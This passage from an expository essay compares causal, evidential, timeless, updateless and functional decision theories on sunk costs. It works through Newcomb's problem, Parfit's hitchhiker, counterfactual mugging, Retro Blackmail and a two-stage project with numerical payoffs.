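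A causal theorist could answer that the agent never faced both choices at once. It couldn't settle the bet while choosing the boxes, and it had already chosen the boxes by the time it bet. This explains why each choice was right by the theory's own standard, but the agent could have worked out before making either choice that it would lose 40.

### The agent that can rewrite itself

If an agent following CDT expects to lose in this way, it has a reason to change how it will choose later. Everitt and colleagues describe a contract that costs $300,000 and makes the signer pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Before the prediction, signing causes the predictor to expect one box. If an agent following CDT starts with even odds on the box being full, it values signing and taking one box at $700,000, against $501,000 for not signing and taking both, so it signs. After the prediction,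 the contract can't affect the contents of the box, so the agent refuses to sign. An agent following EDT never signs, because it expects to take one box anyway and values its position without the contract at $990,000.

An agent that can edit its own program can bind itself without a contract. Soares and Fallenstein imagine one that is about to play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the agent can edit itself before it is copied, the copy will contain the edit too, so the agent makes itself cooperate and gets 2 instead of 1. If it can edit itself only after it is copied, the edit won't affect the copy, so the agent leaves its program alone and both defect.

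By the same reasoning, CDT's recommendation depends on when the prediction was made. Suppose a firm following CDT can rewrite its decision procedure at noon on Wednesday and will decide on Friday, without having seen its bank balance, whether to finish the project in a bad market. If the bank makes its forecast on Thursday, it will examine the new procedure. By the earlier figures, a rule of finishing is then worth 40 and a rule of quitting 5, so the firm adopts the rule of finishing. If the bank made its forecast on Tuesday, the firm's choice of rule cannot affect whether the money is there, and quitting is better by 5. The firm therefore adopts a procedure that finishes if the forecast came after noon on Wednesday and quits if it came before.

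By Friday both forecasts would be in the past, but the rewritten firm treats only Tuesday's as fixed. It continues to choose what would have been best as of Wednesday noon, when its later choices, and anyone's later forecasts of them, were still open. Everything before then is fully sunk, including its own previous decisions and whatever others did because they foresaw its conduct. Arbital's *Son of CDT* uses that name for the procedure such an agent would write. The dividing line is strictly causal, so if a predictor examines the old program on Thursday and works out what the new one will do, the new program treats that forecast as fixed, like Tuesday's, because it doesn't depend causally on the rewrite.

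One objection is that the date is arbitrary. Two agents could have identical options and prospects on Friday and still choose differently because one rewrote itself on Monday and the other on Wednesday. Arbital calls the time of the rewrite "a special moment of magical significance" to the new agent, and any further agents it creates will inherit the same date. The causal theorist can reply that noon on Wednesday was the first time the agent could affect its later procedure, and that it holds earlier forecasts fixed for the same reason a shop owner holds last year's rent fixed. This reply assumes that a rewrite affects only the agent's future. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski shows that the theory of self-modification can be separated from this assumption. His formal account leaves it to the description of each decision problem to specify what a rewrite can affect.

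A more practical objection is that other people can exploit the agent's attitude to the time before the date. In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem, a researcher has a copy of an agent's original program and a virus that would cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each. The agent can deactivate the virus by paying the researcher $100 million, and the researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent can rewrite itself after the researcher gets the program but before any virus is released.

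An agent that a researcher may blackmail with a virus would do well to rewrite itself to refuse payment, since the researcher could foresee the rewrite from the agent's original program and would then not release the virus. Under CDT, the agent has no reason to do so, because its rewrite can't change a forecast based on the original program. If the researcher is going to release the virus anyway, an agent that refuses to pay loses $50 million more than one that pays. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent sure of being blackmailed might even give up $49 million to avoid the rewrite. An earlier chance to rewrite itself wouldn't help, since the researcher works from the program the agent started with.

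They conclude that CDT is unstable, because an agent following it would choose to stop following it, and that letting the agent repair itself doesn't produce a satisfactory theory. They say that EDT is similarly unstable. For example, the agent that might look into the box could gain, before looking, by making itself take one box whatever it saw.

Causal theorists needn't accept that this counts against their account of rational choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can agree that before the prediction a person should cultivate a disposition to take one box, and still hold that taking one box is irrational. On this view, a theory of choice evaluates an act in the agent's actual circumstances, even if they result from earlier mistakes. This is close to the usual advice about sunk costs, which is also to take a bad starting point as given.

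The reply works better for Newcomb's problem than for Retro Blackmail, where the agent is still preparing and CDT recommends the wrong preparation. Soares and Fallenstein attribute the mistake to the agent holding fixed what its copy in the researcher's forecast does. The agent supposes that it could adopt the change while the copy declined, but both run the same program on the same problem and must reach the same answer.

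## Timeless decision theory: when an earlier output is not fixed

Timeless decision theory builds this constraint into the agent's model of its situation, so the agent never imagines itself and an exact copy reaching different answers. The model is a causal diagram in which each node stands for a variable, such as whether a pavement is wet, and arrows run from causes to their direct effects. An agent following CDT evaluates an act by setting the node for the act, ignoring whatever would normally have caused it, and working out what changes further along the arrows. Because the arrows run forward in time, nothing before the act changes. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) keeps this method and adds two things to the diagram.

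### Nodes for computations

The first addition deals with uncertainty about calculations. Yudkowsky imagines two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are about to multiply 678 by 987. Someone has inspected every transistor in both machines but hasn't done the multiplication. She knows the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168 and thinks the two equally likely. In an ordinary causal diagram, the displays would be independent once she knew the physical state of both machines. She would then have to give a probability of 1/4 to Mongolia showing 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168, which she knows can't happen if both machines work. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the product itself, with an arrow to each display. The node represents her uncertainty about the arithmetic, and he doesn't claim that the product is a separate thing that physically acts on the machines.

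He also distinguishes an algorithm, such as multiplication, from a computation, such as multiplying 678 by 987. Two runs of the same algorithm share a node only if they have the same input.

The second addition is a node for the agent's decision, treated as the output of a computation. Yudkowsky's example is Andy, whose mind runs on a computer. At seven in the morning, experimenters copy him and put the copy through Newcomb's problem. They fill the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. Andy makes his own choice at eight. One node stands for the output of Andy's computation. Arrows run from it to the copy's choice and to Andy's, and another arrow runs from the copy's choice to the contents of the box. An observer who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Andy will take one box should therefore give the same chance to the box being full.

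Yudkowsky holds that Andy should use this diagram too. He contrasts Andy with Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand games and can tell what the box contains from any other player's choice. On his own turn, Bob treats the contents as independent of his choice, so he uses one model for everyone else and another for himself.

To decide, a TDT agent sets the node for the computation it is now running to each possible output in turn, works out the consequences, and returns the best output. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, give a formula for functional decision theory that also expresses this core of TDT. If C is the output of the computation and s a possible state of the world, the value of output a is

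T(a) = Σ P(s | do(C = a)) u(s, a).

TDT's formula uses do(C = a) where CDT's uses do(a), so a TDT agent intervenes on the computation that produces its act rather than on the act itself.

### What the theory holds fixed

Setting a node affects only what is downstream of it, meaning what can be reached from it by following arrows. If a past cost X is not downstream of C, its expected value is the same for every output and cancels as before. If X is downstream of C, its expected value can differ between outputs. TDT therefore holds a past event fixed unless it depends on the computation the agent is now running. The event's date does not matter, because the dependence, as Soares and Levinstein put it, "is not time-sensitive".

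TDT doesn't treat a past event as varying with a choice just because the two are correlated. In one of Yudkowsky's cases, which resembles the earlier parasite and kitten case, a gene makes people both inclined to chew gum and prone to fatal throat abscesses, which gum helps prevent. The gene influences which computation a person runs, but no arrow leads from that computation's output back to the gene. A TDT agent therefore holds its genes fixed and chews gum, as a CDT agent does.

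Yudkowsky doesn't think a choice changes the past. He discusses Martin Gardner's version of Newcomb's problem, in which one box contains a large number written on paper, and the agent wins $1 million if the number is prime. The predictor wrote a prime only if it expected the agent to take just that box. Gardner pointed out that no act of will can make a composite number prime. Yudkowsky agrees, but adds that an agent can't change its own decision either, because the decision is also the fixed output of a fixed computation. He prefers to say that the decision determines the outcome.

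This means that every option a TDT agent considers, except the one it will choose, is logically impossible. Yudkowsky defends this by arguing that the agent doesn't yet know which options are impossible. An agent following CDT imagines Andy and his copy choosing differently, even though it can already see that this is impossible. A causal theorist could answer that we should test each option by imagining some outside force pressing Andy's button for him, after the experimenters have filled or emptied the box. That would separate his act from his copy's, and he would get more by taking both boxes.

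Soares and Levinstein borrow a case from Ahmed in which they expect fewer people to side with CDT. Death has predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will meet you there. You value your life at $1,000, and travel is free. Death predicts your decisions perfectly but can't predict a truly random coin, which you can buy for $1. With the coin, you have an even chance of surviving, so buying it is worth $499. Without it, you will certainly die. Under CDT, Death's destination is fixed, so if d is the probability that he is going to Damascus, choosing Damascus is worth $1,000(1 − d) and choosing Aleppo is worth $1,000d. At least one of these is $500 or more, so an agent following CDT doesn't buy the coin. Under FDT, Death's destination varies with the output of your decision procedure, so choosing either city is worth nothing and you buy the coin. Soares and Levinstein allow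 that some other version of CDT might also recommend buying it.

### The project again

In the two-stage project, the firm's present input includes the news of a bad market, so the diagram has a separate node for the present computation. The payment of 80 could still depend on this node, because a firm deciding whether to start may forecast what it will do if the market is bad. But with these figures, the forecast makes no difference. Starting is worth 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 80 = 22 if the firm will stop in a bad market, and 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 85 = 20 if it will finish. Both are greater than 0, so the firm would have started either way.

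The 80 is therefore sunk under TDT as well. The firm compares −85 for finishing with −80 for stopping, and stops. The commenter in the 2014 exchange who denied any conflict was right about projects like this one.

### A question put twice

The following example, which is not from the literature, shows a past decision that TDT doesn't hold fixed. An experimenter asks a woman the same question on two occasions and erases her memory of the first before the second. Saying yes costs her 10 each time, and saying no costs nothing. If she says yes both times, she earns 30, but a single yes earns her nothing. She knows these rules but can't tell which occasion she is in.

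Her input is the same both times, so both answers come from one computation. Under TDT, she compares saying yes twice, which is worth 30 − 20 = 10, with saying no twice, which is worth 0, so she says yes. She also says yes under EDT if she is certain that her two answers match.

Under CDT, she treats the other answer as independent of this one and assigns probability q to its being yes. Saying yes now is worth 30q − 10 − 10q and saying no is worth −10q, so she says yes only if 30q is more than 10, or q is more than 1/3. She therefore gives whichever answer she expects herself to give, and either expectation turns out to be correct. CDT alone doesn't determine which expectation she starts with.

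Now suppose two yeses earn only 15. Under TDT, she compares 15 − 20 = −5 with 0 and says no. Under CDT, she says yes if q is more than 2/3, because a second yes would then bring in more than its own cost of 10. If this is the second occasion, she has already made the first payment, but under TDT she still counts it against saying yes. By contrast, someone who commits the sunk cost fallacy would be keener to pay again because she had already paid once.

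If the experimenter leaves the woman's memory alone, her second input includes a record of her first answer. The two occasions now involve different computations, although she follows the same rule on both. If her second answer has no influence on her first, she has made the first payment whichever option she chooses.

| Reward for two yeses | Memory erased: yes / no | Remembers saying yes: yes / no |
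| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 10 / 0 | 10 / −10 |
| 15 | −5 / 0 | −5 / −10 |

With a reward of 15 and her memory intact, she should say yes the second time, since another 10 will get her 15. This is the usual advice about sunk costs. She would have done better never to begin, but that is no longer relevant to her choice. The two answers could still be linked if she had predicted her second answer when giving her first. Her first answer would then depend on the later computation through the prediction, even though the inputs differ.

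### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, someone else forecasts the agent's choice. A selfish driver stops for a man dying of thirst in the desert and will take him to town only if he will pay $1,000 once they arrive. The driver is excellent at reading faces, so a false promise won't work. The man is equally selfish and values the rescue at $1,000,000.

Under CDT, he will refuse to pay in town, because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. He knows this in the desert, so he can't honestly say that he will pay, and the driver leaves him there with a payoff of 0. Under EDT, he would also refuse to pay and so gets 0, because once he is in town he already knows that he has been rescued, and paying would give him no further good news.

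Under TDT, the driver's judgement depends on the output of the computation that the man will run in town. If that output is "refuse", the driver sees this and leaves, and the man gets 0. If it is "pay", the man ends with 1,000,000 − 1,000 = 999,000, so he pays. The driver needn't be infallible for paying to be the better policy in advance. If the driver judges correctly with probability p, the expected value is 999,000p for a policy of paying and 1,000,000(1 − p) for a policy of refusing, so paying is better if p exceeds about 0.50025.

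The man isn't honouring a sunk cost by paying, because his rescue was a benefit and he has incurred no cost that he might be trying to redeem. His decision is linked to the rescue through a forecast of what he would do with exactly the input he now has. That input includes his memory of the rescue, so remembering it doesn't break the link.

It is less clear how TDT treats the hitchhiker's observation that he has been rescued. LessWrong lists Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems where TDT wins, but also describes a TDT agent as updating on its observations before calculating expected utility. If updating means holding the rescue fixed, he does better by $1,000 if he refuses to pay once he is in town. Yudkowsky's paper doesn't resolve this, because it postpones the formal algorithm to add further steps and ends without presenting it.

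LessWrong's statements can be reconciled if an observation fixes only what doesn't depend on the agent's computation. The rescue does depend on it, so the man doesn't treat the rescue as fixed, and he pays. This reading also explains why TDT loses in counterfactual mugging, where the agent has seen the result of a coin toss that its computation couldn't influence. Soares and Levinstein reason this way about a version of the scandal message in which the threat is termites. Their FDT agent has already received the letter, but considers that paying might change whether she would have received it. She treats whether she has termites as fixed and refuses to pay.

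This reading has an awkward consequence when the past event is a cost. Suppose the project costs 101 to start instead of 80, and the firm can predict its own behavior exactly. Starting has an expected value of 1 if the firm will stop in a bad market and −1 if it will finish, so it starts only if it foresees that it will stop. Once the market is bad, setting the output to "stop" gives −101, while setting it to "finish" gives 0, because the firm would have foreseen this and never started. A firm following TDT on this reading therefore outputs "finish", so it never starts the project and gives up an expected gain of 1.

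A firm that reached this point through a slip in its forecast would finish and lose 106 instead of 101. It would have stopped if the project had cost 80, so its choice changes on the amount test, as it would for someone honouring a sunk cost. The firm would stop if it held the payment fixed because it remembered paying, but a hitchhiker who treated his memory that way would refuse to pay the driver. The firm's mistake comes from ignoring the good market, where it would have made 69, after learning that the market is bad, even though its decision to start depended on both possibilities.

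### Similar procedures with different inputs

TDT gives a definite answer when two computations are identical, and Yudkowsky extends it to computations that provably have the same output. He mentions the schoolboy Gauss, whose teacher told him to add the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss saw that the answer was 5,050 without adding them one by one. A predictor with a similar shortcut for Andy's reasoning could share a node with him, even though it did much less computation.

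A person's past and present decisions are rarely related so closely. In the nearest case in Yudkowsky's paper, Andy chooses in a room with green walls, and the predictor simulates him in rooms of every other colour. If 999 of every 1,000 simulated Andys take one box, the predictor can be 99.9 per cent confident that the real one will too. This assumes Andy doesn't know that green marks the real room. If he does, a small difference in input could produce a large difference in output.

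For an imperfect prediction of this kind, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability to the arrow. He calls his reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" and says that causal diagrams aren't obviously suited to uncertainty about related mathematical facts. He points the arrow toward the prediction because a change in Andy would change the prediction, while a change in the prediction wouldn't change Andy. This reasoning doesn't apply to a woman's decisions on Monday and Friday. Unless she was forecasting on Monday what she would do on Friday, neither decision is a prediction of the other. Both come from the same rule, and Yudkowsky's argument gives no reason to draw an arrow between them in either direction.

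Chris Leong (2018), in *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories*, argues that even a predictor who knows an agent's source code probably won't know exactly what the agent is observing, because of random noise. Leong also doubts that one can usually model an imperfect predictor as right with some fixed probability and guessing otherwise, because its accuracy will vary with the algorithm it is predicting.

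FDT, the subject of Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), has the same gap. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that it still needs an account of when two algorithms are similar and of what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, discuss two approaches to the second problem, one using graphical models and the other proof search.

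The gap can affect what an agent should do even in a simple case. Suppose the experimenter erases the woman's memory as before, with a reward of 30, but paints the room a different colour for the second occasion. She thinks there is a probability r that her other answer would match this one, whichever she gave, and a probability 1 − r that it is no regardless. Saying yes is worth 10r − 10(1 − r) = 20r − 10 and saying no is worth 0, so she should say yes only if r is more than 1/2, but TDT doesn't specify how to work out r.

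## Updateless decision theory: choosing a policy for the whole history

The woman in the repainted room doesn't need to estimate r if she chooses both of her answers together. Of her four policies, saying yes in both rooms is the best, because it earns her 10, while saying yes in only one loses 10 and saying no in both gives 0. She then follows that policy whichever colour she sees. She doesn't use the colour when selecting the policy, so she runs the same calculation on both occasions even though the colours differ. An agent following the later version of updateless decision theory makes all its choices this way.

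### From single outputs to policies

Wei Dai's first version, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, worked on one input at a time. The agent, an algorithm S with input X, has preferences about how certain programs run. One of these programs might be the physical universe, which Wei Dai treats as a program that contains S as a subroutine. For each output Y that it could return on X, the agent estimates how the programs would run if it returned Y, and picks the output with the highest expected utility. Since it doesn't know every mathematical fact, it gets these estimates from a "mathematical intuition subroutine", whose workings Wei Dai left as an open problem.

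The agent never changes the probability of a program in light of X. It uses X only to find where its output makes a difference. If a program never runs S on X and doesn't depend on the output in some other way, it runs identically whatever the agent chooses, so the agent can ignore it. LessWrong describes the first version as EDT without observations, because the agent conditions on its act but not on what it has seen.

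An agent that chooses one output at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. In LessWrong's example, someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose the agent thinks its simulated choice is $20 with probability q and sees no link between that choice and its present one. The expected value is $20q for taking $20 and $10(1 − q) for taking $10, so the agent takes $10 whenever q is less than 1/3.

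Wei Dai had assumed that choosing each output well would produce the best overall pattern. He recalls this in a comment on *UDT1.01*, a series of posts that the LessWrong user Diffractor began in March 2024. After finding an apparent counterexample, he published a correction in February 2010. In the corrected version, UDT1.1, the agent sets its input aside, evaluates every complete policy, and then does what the best policy prescribes for that input. If H is a complete history, from the first event to the final payoff, the value of a policy π is

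W(π) = Σ P(H | π) u(H),

where P is the agent's prior and the sum covers every history. In the coin example, always taking $20 is worth 20, always taking $10 is worth 10, and any mixture is worth 0.

Comparing every policy is rarely practical. An agent that makes ten choices between two acts, and sees one of two possible observations between consecutive choices, has 1,023 possible inputs and about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ policies. Diffractor adds that the prior must already contain an enormous amount of information about how the world responds to each policy.

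### The project evaluated in advance

The firm has eight policies in the two-stage project. In four of them, it does not start the project, and each of these is worth 0. The other four are as follows.

| Policy after starting | Expected value |
| --- | --- |
| Finish in either market | 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 85 = 20 |
| Finish only in a good market | 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 80 = 22 |
| Finish only in a bad market | −0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 85 = −82 |
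| Never finish | −80 |

A firm following UDT therefore starts, and quits if the market is bad. It does the same in the version that costs 101 to start, because it still considers the good market when it chooses what to do in a bad one. A firm following TDT might refuse to start in that version.

In the original project, once the market is bad, quitting is better than continuing by 5. The firm reaches a bad market with probability 0.4, so the two best policies differ by 0.4 × 5 = 2 when evaluated in advance. The same relation holds in any decision tree that meets two conditions. First, the probability and payoff of each history depend only on what happens in that history, including the agent's own acts. Second, the agent remembers what it has seen and done, so it can receive a given input at only one point in the tree.

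Take a policy π and an input h that the agent will receive with positive probability P(h) if it follows π. Separate the histories that pass through h from those that don't:

W(π) = P(h) W(π | h) + R.

Here W(π | h) is the expected payoff once the agent has learned h, and R is the contribution of all the other histories. What π prescribes from h onward applies only in histories that pass through h, so changing it leaves R the same. P(h) also stays the same, because it depends only on earlier events. The change therefore alters W(π) by exactly P(h) times the change in W(π | h). If another continuation had a higher expected payoff given h, adopting it would raise W(π), so π would not have been the best policy. The best policy must therefore prescribe what an agent that updated on h would choose, except that the two may break ties differently.

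Any past cost is part of every history through h, so it cancels within W(π | h). Under these two conditions, UDT therefore gives the usual advice to ignore sunk costs. The result does not cover the woman whose memory the experimenter erased, because she received the same input at two points.

The result also answers a common worry that an updateless agent ignores evidence. Wei Dai imagines an agent that must give the probability of red before each draw from an urn of five red and five white balls, and is scored logarithmically for accuracy. Its forecast after one red ball affects its score only in the sequences that begin with red, and the next ball is red in 4/9 of those. The best policy therefore assigns red a probability of 4/9 after one red ball, as an updating agent would.

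UDT gives no guidance at a point that the best policy never reaches. If the project cost 110 to start, the best policy would be not to start, and all instructions for what to do in a bad market after starting would have the same value in advance. To get guidance, a firm that had started anyway would need a prior that allowed for starting by mistake. However small the probability of that mistake, P(h) would then be positive and the firm would quit.

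### A sponsor who forecasts the choice

The proof fails if the probability of one history depends on what the agent would do in another. Suppose that, before the project begins, a sponsor predicts whether the firm would finish it even in a bad market, and immediately pays the firm 50 if the prediction is yes. In a history where the firm gets the 50 and then finds a good market, it never has to decide whether to finish in a bad one. But the probability of that history still depends on what the firm would decide in a bad market.

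If the sponsor predicts perfectly, the policy of always finishing is worth 20 + 50 = 70 and the policy of quitting in a bad market is worth 22. A firm following UDT therefore finishes in a bad market. By then it has the sponsor's money, so finishing leaves it with 50 − 85 = −35, and quitting would leave it with 50 − 80 = −30. Firms following CDT or EDT would quit, since they know the money has arrived. On the reading of TDT in which the hitchhiker pays, a firm treats the bad market as fixed but not the payment, compares −35 with −80, and finishes.

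The sponsor's forecast doesn't have to be perfect. Let r be the probability that it is right, whichever policy the firm has, and suppose the firm can't see its balance until the project ends. Always finishing is worth 20 + 50r and quitting in a bad market is worth 22 + 50(1 − r), so finishing is better if r is more than 0.52. An EDT firm that has seen the bad market compares 50r − 5 with 50(1 − r), and finishes only if r is more than 0.55. Its threshold is higher because it counts the loss of 5 in full, while the UDT firm gives that loss a weight of 0.4.

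If the firm can see its balance, it can also adopt a policy of finishing in a bad market only if the sponsor has paid. If the sponsor forecasts what the firm would do after receiving the money, this policy is worth 70r + 22(1 − r), which is more than quitting is worth when r exceeds about 0.51.

The UDT firm's choice violates separability, because the firm would quit if the tree began in the bad market, with the same 50 in the bank and no forecast. But the 80 it has spent gives it no reason to finish. If starting costs s, always finishing is worth 150 − s with a perfect sponsor, and quitting in a bad market is worth 102 − s. The difference is 48 whatever s is, so a larger s can stop the firm from starting but can't strengthen the case for finishing.

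In a different case, a past loss does affect a choice under UDT. In an example from LessWrong, Alice has threatened to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her, and he steals a small amount. Under CDT she lets it go, because the theft has already happened and revenge would leave her worse off. To add some numbers, suppose she loses 10 from the theft and another 20 if she takes revenge. Bob steals with probability 0.02 from people who take revenge and 0.9 from people who don't. A policy of revenge then has an expected loss of 0.02 × 30 = 0.6, compared with 0.9 × 10 = 9 for a policy of letting thefts go, so under UDT Alice takes revenge.

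The stolen 10 doesn't cancel here because the probability of losing it differs between the policies. Its size can also change her choice. If the theft took less than about 0.45 from her, a policy of revenge would no longer be worthwhile. The amount matters because it is what she keeps when Bob decides not to steal. Revenge isn't worth more to her as a way of redeeming a larger loss, so she isn't honouring a sunk cost, though it may look that way. If Bob would steal with probability 0.9 whatever her policy, she would let the theft go however much he took.

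### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a harder case for UDT. Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over $100 on tails. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks for the $100. The coin has landed tails, Omega has explained the arrangement, and the agent will never meet Omega again.

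An agent that updates on the toss compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses to pay. Under UDT, if Omega predicts perfectly, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 and the policy of refusing is worth 0, so the agent pays. Paying remains the better policy if the predictor is right with a probability above 0.505. The hitchhiker is alive because he is someone who pays, but the agent facing Omega gets nothing in return, since Omega would have given the $10,000 only if the toss had gone the other way.

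LessWrong reports general agreement that an agent able to commit itself in advance should commit to paying, but the main theories differ about when it would do so. According to LessWrong's entry on UDT, if Omega predicts by copying the agent, an agent following CDT would commit only before Omega makes the copy, while an agent following EDT would commit at any time until it learns how the coin landed. LessWrong adds that an agent that suspects it might be the simulated copy may decide to pay under CDT or EDT, since its answer could then earn the money for the real agent.

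In the comments on *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), by the LessWrong user cousin_it, one commenter suggested that paying Omega was an example of the sunk cost fallacy. Another asked where the earlier investment was.

This is a good objection. The agent has spent nothing before Omega asks for the money, so paying doesn't make up for any earlier loss. If Omega had charged everyone 30 to hear the offer, the value of both policies would fall by 30 and the agent would still pay. The suspicion still has a basis, since someone who pays Omega and someone who finishes a hopeless project both accept a certain loss because of something they can't change. But judged in advance, always finishing the project without a sponsor lowers the expected value from 22 to 20, whereas paying Omega raises it from 0 to $4,950.

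Defenders of UDT often argue that an agent is inconsistent if it would commit to paying but refuses when the time comes. A commenter on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) objected that an agent can avoid this inconsistency without paying. Academics call an agent "sophisticated" if it predicts its own later choices and makes only plans that it will carry out. Such an agent knows that it would refuse on tails, so it never plans to pay. Wei Dai replied that it would still rewrite itself before the toss if it could, and so doesn't endorse its own way of choosing. This criticism is weaker than the charge of inconsistency, and a causal theorist can accept it, as with the disposition to take one box.

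### Bomb and blackmail

UDT violates a principle that the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* and calls Guaranteed Payoffs. It says that an agent certain of its situation and of what each act would bring should choose the act with the highest payoff. The firm with the sponsor's 50 in the bank violates Guaranteed Payoffs when it takes −35 over −30, as does anyone who pays Omega.

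MacAskill's example has much higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. Taking the left-hand box is free, but it may contain a bomb. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put a bomb in the left-hand box if the simulated agent took the right-hand one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note saying that it predicted the agent would take the right-hand box, and the agent can see the bomb in the left-hand one. No one else is alive in the universe, and nobody will ever predict the agent's behaviour again.

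MacAskill argues that under FDT the agent takes the left-hand box and burns to death. UDT gives the same result if the policy concerns what to do on finding such a note. If the agent values its life at D dollars, the policy of taking the left-hand box has an expected cost of D/10²⁴, while taking the right-hand box costs $100. Taking the left-hand box is the better policy unless D is more than 10²⁶.

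A defender can reply that an agent with this policy almost never finds a bomb. The predictor leaves it an empty box, and it saves $100. The horror of the case also depends on its stakes. Suppose that taking the left-hand box costs only $200 when the predictor has tampered with it, and that the predictor is right 99 times in 100. The policy of taking that box then has an expected cost of $2 instead of $100. Losing an extra $100 on the rare occasions when the predictor errs seems much more like an ordinary drawback of a good policy.

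Lower stakes make the choice easier to accept, but the agent still knowingly takes the worse of two certain outcomes. MacAskill also finds Yudkowsky and Soares unclear about whether FDT assesses acts, agents or decision procedures. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks much of the disagreement is semantic and that the two sides have different ideas of what decision theory is for. If so, Bomb can't settle the disagreement, because each side can accept the other's calculation and deny that it answers the right question.

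Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A blackmail victim can avoid ruin by paying $1, and he will never face such a choice again. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay. Schwarz says the victim should of course pay. Under FDT, the victim refuses, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz answers that not being blackmailed is no longer an option, but he concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

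The example works only if the blackmailer predicts very accurately who will pay. Suppose ruin would cost the victim $1,000,000, and the blackmailer approaches only people it expects to pay. If its error rate is one in a thousand, refusing has an expected cost of about $1,000 and paying about $1, so a victim following UDT pays. Refusing is the better policy only if the error rate is below about one in a million.

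Schwarz also questions the claim that agents following FDT do better. Among people already facing the blackmailer, those following CDT lose less. FDT agents do better only if the comparison includes how often each kind of agent is blackmailed. Even then, he points out, someone might set out to punish people for following FDT. In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having a child would make him miserable, but he values existing even in misery. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Under FDT he has the child, because if the theory recommended otherwise he would probably never have been born.

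The father's decision is already in the past, so this is an awkward case for a theory that lets it vary. UDT1.1 partly avoids the problem. If the two men's inputs differ, even if only in the year, one policy can prescribe a child for the father and none for the son. But the father cares about his own life and would not have chosen that policy, so this solution works only if both men choose by the son's preferences.

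Schwarz thinks a better way to design an agent that resists blackmail is to change what it wants. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to surrender will refuse to pay under CDT, and blackmailers will leave him alone. The same method would work on the sponsor. Suppose a firm following CDT dislikes abandoning a project as much as losing a tenth of what it has spent. After spending 80, it would rather lose 5 by finishing than suffer the equivalent of losing 8 by quitting, so the sponsor pays. If starting had cost only 40, quitting would feel like a loss of 4, so the firm would quit and the sponsor would pay nothing. This firm honours sunk costs, and profits from doing so when its dislike is strong enough. The UDT firm finishes in both cases without any such dislike.

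### Partial updatelessness

An agent can be updateless about some facts and not others. In the sponsor example, the firm may treat the state of the market, the sponsor's payment, both, or neither as settled before it compares policies. With a perfect sponsor and a project the firm has started, the values are as follows.

| Treated as settled | Finish in a bad market | Quit in a bad market |
| --- | --- | --- |
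| Neither | 70 | 22 |
| Bad market only | −35 | −80 |
| Payment of 50 only | 70 | 72 |
| Both | −35 | −30 |

The firm finishes in the first two rows and quits in the last two. Whether it treats the payment as settled determines its choice, because the payment is the past event that depends on its policy. The middle rows also show that firms cannot always be ranked from less to more updateless, since each of these two firms updates on a fact that the other leaves open.

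Even full UDT treats whatever is in its prior as fixed. If an agent's builder knew that Omega's coin had landed tails and wrote this into the agent's prior, the agent would refuse to pay. Someone must therefore decide which facts belong in the prior and which count as later observations before UDT can recommend anything.

Soto argues that this decision involves a trade-off. An agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns can respond better to its circumstances, but other agents may exploit that dependence. In a comment on his post, Yudkowsky objected to the idea that an updateless agent has reason to avoid information. On his view, such an agent learns by reacting to news as its past self would have wanted. For example, a firm's policy could be to finish in a bad market only if it has found the sponsor's earlier forecasts accurate. Soto agreed, but replied that the agent must still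 decide in advance which information its actions should depend on, and that agents with different priors will decide differently. They may then fail to coordinate, or commit themselves based on early beliefs that turn out to be poor.

Another commenter proposed updating on the results of calculations but not on observations. The distinction would matter if Omega used the parity of some distant digit of pi instead of a coin. An agent following the proposal would refuse to pay once it had worked out the digit, and would never have a reason to avoid thinking. The commenter accepted that such an agent would lose money if these offers were common, but doubted that they are. Soto replied that philosophers have long questioned whether a sharp line separates mathematical from empirical knowledge. He also doubted that all other agents would refrain from exploiting those that update on calculations.

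Open-minded updatelessness, proposed in July 2023, concerns agents that may later think of possibilities missing from their original prior. Soto describes it as a way to explore which partial commitments look beneficial given what people now know about strategic behaviour, but he doesn't think it removes the trade-off. One commenter defended it as a standard for choice, arguing that the standard itself can recommend abandoning a policy if the agent has specific reasons to expect harm from continuing with it.

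### Which forecasts depend on the policy

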